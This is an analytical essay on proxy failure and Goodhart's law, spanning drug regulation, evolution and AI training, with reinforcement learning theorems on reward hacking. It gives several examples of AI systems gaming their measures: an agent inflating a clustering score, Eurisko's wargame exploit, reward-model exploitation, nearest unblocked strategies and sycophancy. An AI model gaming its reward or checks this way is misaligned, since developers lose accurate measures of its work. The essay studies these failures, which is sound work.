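Suppose a university prefers Ana to Ben, Ben to Carla, and Carla to Ana. No single score can represent these preferences, so the candidates have none to maximise. But the university still has to hire somebody, and if it compares two candidates and then compares the winner with the third, the candidate left out of the first comparison always wins. People could therefore manipulate the order of comparisons instead.

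The evidence that inconsistent goals can help comes from a 2023 study by Zack Dulberg and colleagues, which John and colleagues cite in their reply. The study simulated agents that had to keep several bodily needs in balance. Some agents had a separate learner for each need, while others had one learner that maximised a combined measure. The agents with separate learners adapted better when their environment changed, and they explored without being specifically instructed to. This supports Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' case for diversity, but it is weak evidence about gaming, because the agents' needs were the actual goal and nobody was trying to fake them.

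John and colleagues suggest that regulators could also change proxies often enough that agents don't have time to find exploits, but not so often that agents can't respond to them. This should work best when each exploit takes a long time to find and works on only one proxy. It may backfire if agents can learn a general strategy for pleasing whoever is judging them, which some AI researchers fear varied training will encourage.

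### Why drug regulation improved

Repeated evasion and revision can produce progress. John and colleagues cite the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, who describe how pharmaceutical companies kept finding ways around regulations during the twentieth century and governments kept revising them. Medicines still became much safer than they were when people sold arsenic as a universal cure.

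Congress revised American drug law several times. In 1906 it banned false labels on medicines, but in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the ban covered false statements about ingredients, not false promises of a cure. Congress banned those promises the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the law had not required safety tests. In 1938 Congress required companies to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and removed the need to prove intent. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked.

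This was only partly a treadmill, because some of these changes came from the government learning from disasters rather than responding to evasion. It seems to have been productive for two reasons. People outside the industry could see deaths and birth defects, so they could judge progress toward the goal without relying on the companies' claims. Lawmakers also moved the proxy closer to the goal, from label wording to safety tests and then to trials of whether patients benefited. Hanoi's officials moved their proxy further from the goal when they switched from rat corpses to tails, since a tail doesn't show that the rat is dead.

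Experience with failed rules may also help. *Learning from regulatory failure* describes an experiment in which groups managed a shared resource and chose their own rules. Some groups did badly, apparently because they had not experienced any enforcement, good or bad, before they began discussing it.

Drugs have become safer partly because of regulation and partly because chemistry and medicine advanced. Drug testing still relies on proxies. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. In 1989 a trial that counted deaths found that patients on two of these drugs were more likely to die than patients on a placebo, a danger that more data on heartbeats alone would not have revealed.

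## What the treadmill and the cascade add to the four-way Goodhart taxonomy

American drug law went through several rounds of evasion and revision. The four modes of Goodhart's law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial) describe how a measure can fail within one round. The proxy treadmill describes what happens between rounds, and the proxy cascade describes what happens between levels. A sceptic could suspect that both are only new names for a long series of the same four failures.

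### One act of optimisation

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their basic model, a regulator makes a single selection by scoring every possible state of the world and allowing only those that reach a threshold it has picked.

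Some of the four modes can be divided further. An extremal failure can come from an oversimplified model, or from a real change in how the world or the measuring instrument behaves. For example, a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit becomes a poor guide to storm damage. A causal failure comes from the regulator's intervention. If a company builds enough windmills on a windy site, they slow the wind that made the site attractive.

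In an appendix, John and colleagues regroup the four modes into two pairs. They treat regressional and extremal failures as problems of *inference*, in which the search moves to cases where the proxy is a worse guide but the world itself doesn't change. They treat causal and adversarial failures as problems of *control*, in which somebody's action changes the proxy, the goal or the link between them.

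John and colleagues then fit all four modes to their mechanism, in which some causes affect the proxy and the goal unequally. In the inference cases, these causes produce the noise or the bend in the relationship between proxy and goal. John and colleagues add that even a faulty inference has causal effects once somebody acts on it, so a robot that acts on one makes the measure worse.

A purely regressional failure needn't start a treadmill. A basketball team that signs the tallest applicants will get less skill than their height suggested, but height will predict skill as well among next year's applicants as it did among this year's. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional failure the easiest mode to beat, because a regulator can use Bayes' theorem to discount high scores.

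### Is the treadmill a fifth mode?

The argument that the treadmill is nothing new has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A treadmill consists of rounds. In each one, optimisation separates a proxy from its goal, and the regulator then changes the proxy.
2. Every such separation belongs to at least one of the four modes.
3. Changing the proxy is a response to a separation, not another way of causing one.
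4. A treadmill is therefore a series of ordinary Goodhart effects, not a fifth kind.

Premise 2 is the hardest to establish. Manheim has described the classification of single-agent failures as complete, but *Embedded Agency* counts "(at least) four" mechanisms. Still, the modes are broad enough to cover some less obvious cases. For example, when grades rise until the best students tie at an A, the grading scale fails in the same way as the wind gauge.

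A revision can make a measure worse, as when Hanoi's officials switched from counting rat corpses to counting tails, but this does not refute premise 3. A badly chosen proxy is an open failure until agents or selection begin to optimise it, and premise 2 covers what happens after that.

McCoy and Haig's reconstruction of the pregnancy hormone CG provides a test with three steps.

| What embryos did | What became unreliable | Mode |
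|---|---|---|
| Made CG, which imitates the mother's LH | Whatever check mothers had used before | Adversarial, by causal means |
| Gained extra copies of the CG gene | High output as a sign of healthy cells | Adversarial, by causal means |
| Made CG last longer in the blood | A high level as a sign of high output | Adversarial, by causal means |

The last two steps closely match what Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect, in which an agent finds and changes a cause of the metric that used to be constant or unobserved. Here, those causes are the number of gene copies and the hormone's half-life. Some embryos presumably also passed by luck, which would add a regressional failure. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the modes often occur together.

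The reduction therefore works for this case, and John and colleagues could accept it, since they describe the treadmill as a second-order dynamic that arises from proxy failure. But the classification is the same all three times. It leaves out how much hormone mothers had come to require and which strategies embryos already had, and both affect what happens next.

### What the reduction leaves out

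Manheim and Garrabrant come closest to describing a sequence in their model of Campbell's law. The regulator's measure is its goal plus some other factor. An agent sees the measure and ties its own goal to that factor, so when the regulator selects high scorers, it also selects what the agent wants. The model ends there, whereas a treadmill also requires the regulator to notice the gaming and choose another measure. That raises the questions of how quickly the regulator responds and whether gaming still benefits the agent afterwards.

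One round of selection can also affect the next. Suppose a score is the sum of quality and another part that varies equally, and a breeder chooses parents who average 2 points above the rest. On average, one of those points comes from quality. If the other comes from luck, the offspring keep only the point from quality. If it comes from a trick that they inherit as fully as quality, they keep both points, and the trick is already more common when the next round starts. Both cases begin as the same regressional failure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this kind of evolutionary selection in a footnote but leave it out of their model.

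The order of selection and intervention also matters. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains students in general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between their scores on different tests. A college might admit the top 10 per cent of applicants on an entrance test and also train people until they are all equally good at exam technique. Suppose scores on the entrance test and the final exam are each the sum of knowledge, technique and luck, which are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the college admits students before training them, they score about 10 points higher on the final exam than an average trained applicant would. If it trains all the applicants before the entrance test, the students it admits score about 12 points higher. Both plans involve one noisy selection and one intervention on a shared cause,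 so listing the Goodhart modes in each would not distinguish them.

Lock-in depends on what other regulators do. The basic model has only one regulator, which can drop a bad measure without falling behind anyone. The model therefore can't represent the first-mover disadvantage that can keep peahens choosing long tails.

The claim that treadmills make systems more complex is less secure. John and colleagues acknowledge that biological complexity has other sources, such as the build-up of neutral mutations. Regulators can also simplify their measures, as OpenAI did when it reorganised its Model Spec.

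The reduction doesn't apply to the proxy cascade, which is a claim about what limits failures, and so how long they last, rather than a way for measures to fail. The fake accounts at Wells Fargo were an adversarial failure regardless of how much competition the bank faced. The cascade adds the prediction that stronger competition would have ended them sooner. That prediction may be wrong, but it isn't part of the taxonomy.

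### Earlier accounts of repeated exploitation

AI safety researchers described the cycle of exploit and patch before McCoy and Haig named the treadmill in 2020. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* considers an AI that ranks an undesirable option highest. If the designers penalize that option, the AI may next choose the most similar option that escapes the penalty. A version on the Alignment Forum, *nearest unblocked*, predicts that the problem will recur whenever designers try to patch it and the range of available strategies then widens again.

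Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, is an early example. It designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each side to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, which could also fight. This tactic, one of several ways the program found around a restriction, prompted a change in the rules.

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy and extends the taxonomy to systems with several agents. The paper adds five failure modes:

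- **Accidental steering:** agents together push a system somewhere that at least one of them did not anticipate.
- **Coordination failure:** agents clash even though their goals are compatible.
- **Adversarial optimisation:** an opponent exploits a victim's incomplete model of the system.
- **Input spoofing and filtering:** an opponent fakes or hides the evidence that a victim learns from.
- **Goal co-option:** an opponent takes control of the system that a victim runs or relies on.

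Several of the paper's examples are dynamic. Two pricing programs on Amazon, each responding to the other, raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars. The price escalated, but this wasn't a treadmill because nobody revised a measure in response to gaming. In another, a system predicts more crime in areas with many minority residents, which leads to more policing there and so to more recorded crime. Retraining on those records reinforces the original prediction. Repeated revision can therefore entrench an error even if nobody is exploiting the measure.

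In a 2023 guide to designing metrics, Manheim treats repeated failure as something to plan for. The evaluator has to work out how people could game each new measure, and secret criteria leak as people see who gets rewarded. The guide also covers effects between levels. A sports team may use sprint times to judge athleticism, which is only loosely related to winning. Managers who run a measurement system may corrupt it if their own success depends on the results.

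Mario Biagioli and Alexandra Lippman had already described the basic cycle in research evaluation in 2020, when they wrote that new metrics "carry the seed of their never-ending tuning and hacking". John and colleagues quote this passage in their 2024 article. The article's more distinctive contributions are its argument that selection at the top limits failures below, and its use of McCoy and Haig's work in biology to explain why old measures survive and accumulate.

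El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine a single round of optimisation more closely in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimising a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. This result helps predict how badly one round could go, while the treadmill concerns how many rounds there will be.

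### Decisions in AI training

The number of rounds can change how developers should respond to an exploit. Suppose patching an exploit takes two days, while redesigning the whole check takes eight and prevents further exploits. If each patch has the same chance *p* of being followed by another exploit, the expected number of patches is 1/(1 − *p*).

| Chance of another exploit after each patch | Expected patches | Expected days of patching |
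|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 75% | 4 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 |

Patching takes less time than redesign if the chance is below 75 per cent, and more if it is above. Every exploit in all three rows might be adversarial, so the mode alone can't determine which to choose. Developers could estimate *p* by keeping a dated record of each environment's exploits and patches. The calculation leaves out the harm an exploit does before anyone notices it, and counting that harm would favour redesign. It also assumes that the redesign works permanently. Manheim's guide recommends setting a date to review any metric and deciding in advance what would trigger an earlier review.

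Knowing the mode still helps developers choose a repair. They can discount a noisy score, but that won't stop a model from skipping tests. For extremal failures, they can limit optimisation, for example with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Manheim's 2018 paper notes that such limits don't protect a system from other agents that exploit it.

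Some problems that look like a treadmill call for changing the targets rather than adding another patch or budgeting for more patches. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent sorting items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent found that it could raise the coherence score by making more and smaller clusters, even though the deepest levels ended up with single items. The researchers restricted the number of levels and added another measure. In 15 runs with more than 150 iterations, the agent never met all three criteria for a usable hierarchy at once, and the researchers concluded that the criteria structurally conflicted. The original gaming fits the start of a treadmill, but the remedy was to reconsider which combination of targets was achievable.

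Thinking in terms of proxy chains is also a reason to test changes together as well as separately. Manheim's accidental steering can occur when several changes are each safe alone but together cross a threshold. Suppose a chatbot becomes harmful when its flattery exceeds 10 on some scale, and three changes to its training each add 4. Each change passes a separate test, but together they reach 12. Something similar may have happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

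A test of the finished model can catch such a failure if it uses a measure that training did not optimise. It won't show which link failed, so developers need to test each link separately and repeat those tests after each repair, since retraining the policy can make the reward model inaccurate again.

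## Whether proxy failure is inevitable, and what follows for AI risk

People who call proxy failure inevitable may mean that an imperfect proxy is always under pressure to diverge from the goal, that it always does diverge, or that the divergence always does harm. John and colleagues claim only that the pressure is always there, and only for systems where agents get feedback on the proxy and can raise it in many ways. They expect divergence when nothing counterbalances the pressure, so their title calls proxy failure an "inherent risk".

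John and colleagues also don't think that divergence between a proxy and its goal is always harmful. A regulator may be able to tolerate a noisier proxy, and a dieter benefits when sweetness stops tracking calories. But they think proxy failure may be persistent and far-reaching when the regulator faces few constraints of its own, as in some human institutions.

### Corruption that stops partway

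Braganza, a co-author of the article, had earlier used stronger language in the title of a 2019 paper, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, which revised a 2018 draft. "Corruption" means that people's working practices favour the proxy over the goal. Despite the title, the abstract predicts that a system will settle at some equilibrium level of corruption, and the 2022 version dropped "inevitable corruption" from its title.

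The 2022 model simulates 100 people who compete on a proxy but may also care about a shared goal. As in Baker's picture of incentives, the proxy and the goal are two directions, 45° apart in the main version. Each person's practice points somewhere between them, and each person chooses how much effort to make. Those with low proxy scores risk losing their place to a newcomer, who copies a successful competitor's practice with a small random change. Practices drift towards the proxy if nobody cares about the goal, but the drift stops partway if people care about it moderately.

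It stops because people who contribute less to the goal have less reason to work hard. A simplified calculation shows how this can outweigh the advantage of aiming at the proxy. Suppose that a person gains 1 for each unit they contribute to the goal, loses *e*²/10 by exerting effort *e*, and gets no prize for winning. Their best effort is then 5 times the cosine of the angle between their practice and the goal.

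| Practice | Effort | Proxy score | Contribution to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the proxy | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Halfway between | 4.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Aimed at the goal | 5.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 |

Selection on the proxy favours the halfway practice because it produces the highest proxy score. In the full model, people also want to win, which moves the favoured practice closer to the proxy. Fiercer competition makes practices drift faster but hardly changes where they end up. It also makes people unhappier, and beyond a certain point it reduces total effort because many give up. Braganza calls the result *lock-in* because people know they are contributing less than they could, yet the system stays where it is. When Braganza let people choose their own practices instead of inheriting them, those practices ended up about twice as far from the proxy.

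Even complete corruption need not be harmful in this model. If the angle between the proxy and the goal is 45°, effort aimed entirely at the proxy still contributes 71 per cent of its amount to the goal, and it does damage only if the angle is more than 90°. But the hopeful result depends on motivation, and Braganza chose its strength rather than measuring it. A candidate policy in AI training may have no such motive, although earlier training may supply something similar.

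### A budget of ten

In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied when maximising a proxy makes things worse. In their model, the goal depends on several features of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They proved that if optimisation settles at a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible level. This is because, as long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, moving resources from it to a measured feature raises the proxy.

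Suppose a school has 10 hours a week to divide between tested subjects (*a* hours) and untested ones (*b* hours), and the proxy is *a* alone. The table shows one possible route, on which *a* rises at every step, for two different goals.

| *a* | *b* | Goal is √*a* + √*b* | Goal is ln *a* + ln *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
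| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | Falls without limit as *b* approaches 0 |

Both goals improve at first, because the school starts with unused hours, and both peak when it divides the hours equally. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the goals get worse. The school still ends up better off than it started if the goal uses square roots, but with logarithms, losing the last minutes of untested subjects outweighs any gain in tested ones, and only a minimum requirement for *b* would limit the damage.

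A proxy can also omit something that matters without doing any harm. If the goal were 2*a* + *b*, spending every hour on tested subjects would be the best plan.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore needed a further condition to guarantee serious harm. For any level of value, the feasible states with at least that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means you can't keep reducing one feature forever, use the freed resources to increase others, and stay above that level. Under this condition, the loss can be arbitrarily large if some feature omitted from the proxy can fall far enough.

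In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth considers this condition too weak because the features may have minimum levels that prevent the harm. It is also too strong because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, and proxies can fail such goals too. For example, the square-root goal can't fall below zero, but over-optimising *a* still lowers it from 4.47 to 3.16.

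Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best feasible state has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then fails to reach the best state, as it does for both goals in the table. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves us worse off than doing nothing.

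Whether Actual Balance holds can depend on the starting point. With the square-root goal, a school that starts at one hour of each gains 1.16 from maximising the proxy, while one that starts at five hours of each loses 1.31. A school that splits its time equally breaks even at two and a half hours of each. A system that already works well therefore has more to lose from the same proxy. The loss of 1.31 is also the most that it would be worth giving up to find and pursue the true goal instead.

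These results concern the end state of optimisation, so they don't establish how soon the harm begins. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that a regulator can reach the best state by repeatedly changing the proxy. If a school spends nine hours on tested subjects (*a*) and one on untested subjects (*b*), a little more *b* adds three times as much to the square-root goal as a little more *a*, so the school should move time towards *b*. But Neth points out that this method requires measuring how much each feature matters, and a regulator that could do that would have little need for a proxy.

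### What reinforcement learning theory adds

Joar Skalse and colleagues asked in 2022 whether a proxy could be safe no matter how hard anyone optimised it. They called a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy could raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. They proved that if policies can choose among actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score.

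Suppose plans A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Both rewards rank the plans in the same order. But a policy that picks C 45 per cent of the time and A otherwise averages 1.35 on the true reward and 0.9 on the proxy, so the proxy wrongly ranks it below B. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist. The general theorem shows that a proxy can rank some policies wrongly when all policies are considered, which is much weaker than showing that training will lead to such a mistake or that the mistake will be harmful.

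Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward in small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross. They made each proxy by mixing the true reward with a randomly chosen one. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation increased. This figure depends on the chosen environments and rewards, so it isn't an estimate for commercial AI training, but it is evidence against the idea that the true reward always falls.

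The explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and a reward function corresponds to a direction across it. Suppose the proxy reward points east and the true reward points north-east. Training first moves the policy east, and both rewards rise. The policy then reaches a side that runs south-south-east. Moving along this side still takes it partly east, so the proxy reward keeps rising, but it also takes it away from the north-east, so the true reward falls.

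This suggests a rule for stopping early. If developers know that the true reward points within 45° of the proxy, they can safely follow any path within 45° of the proxy's direction, because that path can't be more than 90° from the true reward's direction. In the example, they would stop at the wall, since sliding along it means moving 67.5° away from east. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their method avoids the fall in true reward, but training may stop while the true reward could still have risen. Developers also need an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards, which they can't work out without knowing something about the true reward.

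Rare, extreme errors in a reward model create a different danger. Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved in 2024 that a policy can exploit such errors to earn an enormous score without improving, and showed that this depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*². About one answer in a trillion then has an error above a million. A policy changed to give such answers one time in a thousand, but otherwise unchanged, raises its average score by at least 1,000, although its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02 nats. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-trillion error would be only about 7, and the same change would raise the average by about 0.007.

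Kwa and colleagues also proved that gradually relaxing the penalty for moving away from the starting policy keeps improving true quality if errors are unrelated to true quality and large errors are rare enough, as with a bell curve. In 2025 Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that errors are unrelated to quality. The kind of outcome stayed the same when extreme values of both error and quality were rare. When extreme errors were common, they found an example in which overoptimisation still occurs.

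The reward models that Kwa's team tested seemed to be the safer kind. But John and colleagues suggest that complex systems tend to produce more extreme outcomes. If so, rewards based on real-world outcomes, such as a company's profits, could be more dangerous than a reward model's ratings of text.

### From the theorems to AI risk

John and colleagues leave a full analysis of AI to other researchers. The formal results don't establish that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. To conclude that, one also has to argue that an AI system's proxy will omit something vital, that optimisation will go far enough to destroy it, that nobody will stop the process in time, and that the damage will be permanent.

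The proxy will plausibly omit something vital, since nobody can write down everything people value. Neth gives two reasons to worry about how far optimisation will go. Developers already optimise heavily and will probably optimise more as computing power grows. A widely used AI system can also spread the effects of one bad proxy across the world.

Whether developers stop training in time depends partly on how much slack they have. Customers are unlikely to punish a company for failures that please them or that take years to appear. Competition may even discourage caution, because a company that stops training early could release a model that scores lower than its rival's.

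Neth recommends optimising a proxy only while things are improving, then stopping to look for a better one. This doesn't require an exact measure of the goal, but somebody has to be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse, which can be hard when the harm is delayed or has several causes. It also requires an AI system that lets people switch it off, which Neth thinks is probably easier to achieve than a perfect proxy.

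Some proxy failures in nature seem to be permanent. The ornithologist Richard Prum describes how male club-winged manakins evolved modified wings that help them win mates but make the species less able to survive. If a species dies out because of such a mating preference, natural selection has corrected the failure only in the sense that other species remain. Humanity could not rely on this kind of correction, because it has no other civilisations that would survive the failure.

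The best evidence against the idea that every flawed proxy leads to disaster is that evolved systems work despite their proxies. Peahens raise chicks, most people who try alcohol don't become addicted, and firms with crude sales targets still make useful products. These examples refute that idea, but they are weaker evidence that AI will be safe, because we mostly see the systems that survived, and more than 99 per cent of all species that ever lived are extinct. The survivors also had many generations to adapt to one another, whereas a training run can take weeks.

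Developers can also choose how much to optimise a proxy, so they can avoid the maximisation that the theorems describe, though holding back has drawbacks. This choice seems to reduce the risk meaningfully where developers can check the results independently and have time to act on them. It offers little protection where a company can't recognise the harm or would lose too much by stopping.

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, warn against "concentrating intelligence in one place" and want AI systems with different objectives and ways of operating. They give the example of a population of programs that play rock-paper-scissors. If all of them always play rock, a mutant that always plays paper takes over, and the population can keep cycling without improving. A varied population forces its members to find better strategies. Kurth-Nelson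 and colleagues also speculate that proxy failure might explain why we see no other intelligent life, because civilisations that share all their information lose the diversity that protects them. There are many other possible explanations, so the lack of observed life is very weak evidence for this one.

King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a similar proposal by Hector Zenil and colleagues, who suggest that diverse AI systems could influence one another without central control. They argue mathematically that any AI with general intelligence will do things its designers did not predict, and that perfect alignment therefore cannot be guaranteed. As with unhackable proxies, the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that serious harm is likely.

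Diversity helps most when systems fail in different ways and the rest can compensate when one fails. But AI systems with similar training may share blind spots, and Vaid's experiments found that agents can copy one another's cheating. Diversity could also increase the danger if a single system can do irreversible harm. If ten systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing such harm, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent.

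## Whether the unified theory explains or only draws analogies

In their reply to the commentaries, John and colleagues ask whether proxy failure is "something akin to a natural law of goal-oriented systems". A theory that covers hormones, sales targets and training algorithms could justify that description by identifying one mechanism that operates in all of them, by describing them all with the same equations, or by letting researchers use a finding in one field to predict something new in another. Predicting across fields would be the hardest of these to do and the most useful.

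John and colleagues claim to have found a common mechanism, in which pressure builds for a proxy to diverge from the goal wherever feedback rewards the proxy and it has some causes the goal doesn't share. They don't claim to have common equations, and they acknowledge that existing models of proxy failure are specific to their fields. They also say it is unclear how these models relate to one another or what a general model would look like.

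### Goals in systems without minds

Describing a common mechanism requires terms that fit every case, but "goal" is hard to apply to a brain circuit. John and colleagues rely on *teleonomy*, which means describing a system as if it had a goal, without assuming that anything in it has a purpose in mind. The biologists Colin Pittendrigh and Ernst Mayr developed the idea in 1958 and 1961 to discuss the behaviour of organisms.

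Bartlett objects in his commentary that without a rule for identifying goals, investigators can assign whichever goal suits their argument. He recommends a test by the philosophers Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich. Roughly, a process has a goal if the system spends energy on it and the result helps to maintain the system. A heart's pumping easily passes this test, but a peahen's choice of mate is harder to classify because it uses energy and doesn't keep her alive. John and colleagues don't adopt this test or propose another.

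Tuomas Pernu has the opposite complaint. If proxy failure doesn't require intentions, he sees no reason to describe it with words like "goal" and "agent". He would use the language of *adaptive control*, the branch of engineering that controls things whose behaviour is uncertain or changing. A controller adjusts a target using a signal about the target's state, and proxy failure occurs when the target also adjusts itself to the controller. Which of the two is in control depends on one's viewpoint, so Pernu judges the outcome from the viewpoint of a system that contains both. In addiction, for example, the dopamine system is working as it should, and we see a failure only when we consider the whole person.

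John and colleagues welcome this as a research programme, but reply that the state a controller aims for is still a goal. They also deny that the larger system always provides the right viewpoint. When a company profits from addiction, for example, the goals of the people in the market arguably matter more than the profit, even though the market is the larger system. Control theory's terms would also need some translation because, as Pernu notes, an engineer's adaptive controller changes its settings, whereas biological adaptation produces new traits over generations.

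### Choosing a different goal

Peter Nonacs argues that two of the biological examples stop being failures once we identify the true goal. A peahen's goal is to have grandchildren, not healthy sons. Healthy sons with dull trains may never mate, so a mother who picks the male with the most impressive train has chosen well. A newborn opossum gains nothing by reaching a teat if its oversized forearms later kill it. Selection should therefore produce the best compromise between the risk of not reaching a teat and the risk of dying later from oversized forearms, and Nonacs concludes that the newborn and its mother have the same goal.

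The argument about opossums goes too far. A mother is equally related to all her young, but a newborn is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose one newborn would have a 30 per cent chance of surviving to breed if it got the last teat, and its sibling would have a 50 per cent chance. The mother does better if the sibling gets the teat, but the first newborn's genes do better if it takes the teat itself, because the sibling's 50 per cent chance counts only half as much to them. Forearms that help a newborn win the race to a teat can therefore spread even when this is against the mother's interest.

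Nonacs is more persuasive about peahens. John and colleagues reply by imagining a second island where a predator catches males with long trains. The birds there would waste less energy on display, so they would be fitter on average. But this reply changes the goal from one peahen's reproductive success to the success of a population, which John and colleagues concede is a contentious goal to assume.

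More generally, they answer that there is no single correct goal. Proxy failure always depends on which regulator, goal and agent one chooses, and disputes often arise because people assume different ones.

### Failures without feedback

Jakob Kapeller and colleagues point out that a proxy can fail without getting worse. Scientific publishers have profit margins of 20 to 40 per cent, partly because researchers write and review papers for them without pay. Profit is therefore a poor measure of what publishers contribute to science, even if margins never rise. Public attention is also a poor measure of whether research helps society, since eugenicists had a huge audience in the 1920s.

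John and colleagues classify such cases as open failures. This lets the theory include them but weakens the claim to have unified them, because open failures can have many unrelated causes, whereas closed failures share a mechanism.

Burns's example of mental shortcuts, which don't become less reliable with use, is a better test of the theory. When people judge how common something is, their decision-making system is the regulator, memory is the agent and ease of recall is the proxy. Burns attributes the shortcut's stability to a lack of competing goals. Under the theory, the shortcut would be stable because nothing rewards memory for making examples easier to recall, so there is no pressure on the proxy. John and colleagues could have counted this case in their favour, but they call it unclear because they want proxies to be single quantities that fit mathematical models of optimisation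 and don't think heuristics qualify. Ease of recall does seem to come in degrees, though.

José-Miguel Fernández-Dols attributes proxy failure to goals rather than proxies. Some goals are easy to check. Doctors have standard tests for death, and checkmate settles a game of chess. Justice and liberty have no such tests, so any measure of them will be partly arbitrary. In Fernández-Dols's view, the main problem in Hanoi was the impossible goal of building a new France in Asia, not the counting of dead rats. Institutions can also last for centuries with proxies that don't work, as long as people believe they are achieving the goal. Churches, for example, have survived even though religious rites don't reliably make people saintly.

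John and colleagues agree that proxies often help justify existing power, and that some goals, including a French Hanoi, should be abandoned. But they argue that an imperfect measure can still bring people closer to an ideal they will never fully reach.

Long-lived bad proxies are a harder problem for the proxy cascade, which predicts that selection at the top limits failures below. No evidence can count against the cascade if theorists can choose the goal after seeing which institutions survived. For example, a defender could say, perhaps correctly, that churches compete for members rather than saintliness, so their rites may serve the relevant goal well.

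### Can the theory be wrong?

A theory that defines failure relative to a goal can still be tested, as long as theorists choose the goal before seeing the outcome. Speed is also relative, and physicists can test claims about it once they specify what it is relative to. As John and colleagues object, Becker and Murphy's model of addiction rules out proxy failure by assumption. A theory would be just as hard to refute if theorists could always find failure by picking some goal that the system does not serve.

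John and colleagues do exclude some cases from proxy failure. Nonacs offered the example of chicks, which rarely carry a visible mark of who their father is, perhaps because a male might kill chicks he could see were not his. John and colleagues reject this example because no signal has failed and the chicks simply do better without one.

However, the idea of pressure makes the theory harder to test. If a proxy gets worse, one can attribute this to the pressure, and if it stays accurate, one can say that something counterbalanced the pressure. A fair test therefore has to specify the counterbalancing forces in advance.

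In his commentary, Keith Harris outlines how biologists might do this by comparing how fast males increase a signal, how fast they find ways to produce it with fewer resources, and how fast females change their preferences.

- If costs hardly change and females adapt quickly, a costly signal can stay honest.
- If males cut costs faster than they increase the signal, cost no longer holds them back, and a treadmill is likely unless something else keeps the signal from growing.
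- If females adapt slowly, inflated signals last longer and the treadmill turns more slowly.

Researchers could in principle measure these speeds before they know whether a signal has failed. Harris proposed the scheme for animal signals, but exam grades have corresponding speeds: how fast grades rise, how fast students find easier ways to earn them, and how fast employers change what they look for.

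### The Price equation

Some mathematics already applies to both evolution and learning. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, has a fuller form that also covers traits that change within the members of a population:

change in average = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

As before, z is the trait and w is success, here scaled so that its average is 1. The added term, E(wΔz), is the average change in z within members, weighted by their success.

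Suppose half the people who deliver rat tails in Hanoi hunt wild rats and the other half raise rats, and each group grows or shrinks in proportion to the number of tails its members deliver.

| | Tails per hour | Wild rats killed per hour | w | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Farmers | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% | 75% |

Average tails per hour rise from 2 to 2.5, and Cov(w, tails) is 0.5. Average wild rats killed fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and Cov(w, kills) is −0.25. If the remaining hunters also learned to kill two rats an hour instead of one, E(wΔz) would be 0.25, cancelling the loss. The same calculation would work for genes in a population or habits in a brain.

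Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the equation to derive a general formula for learning and selection:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

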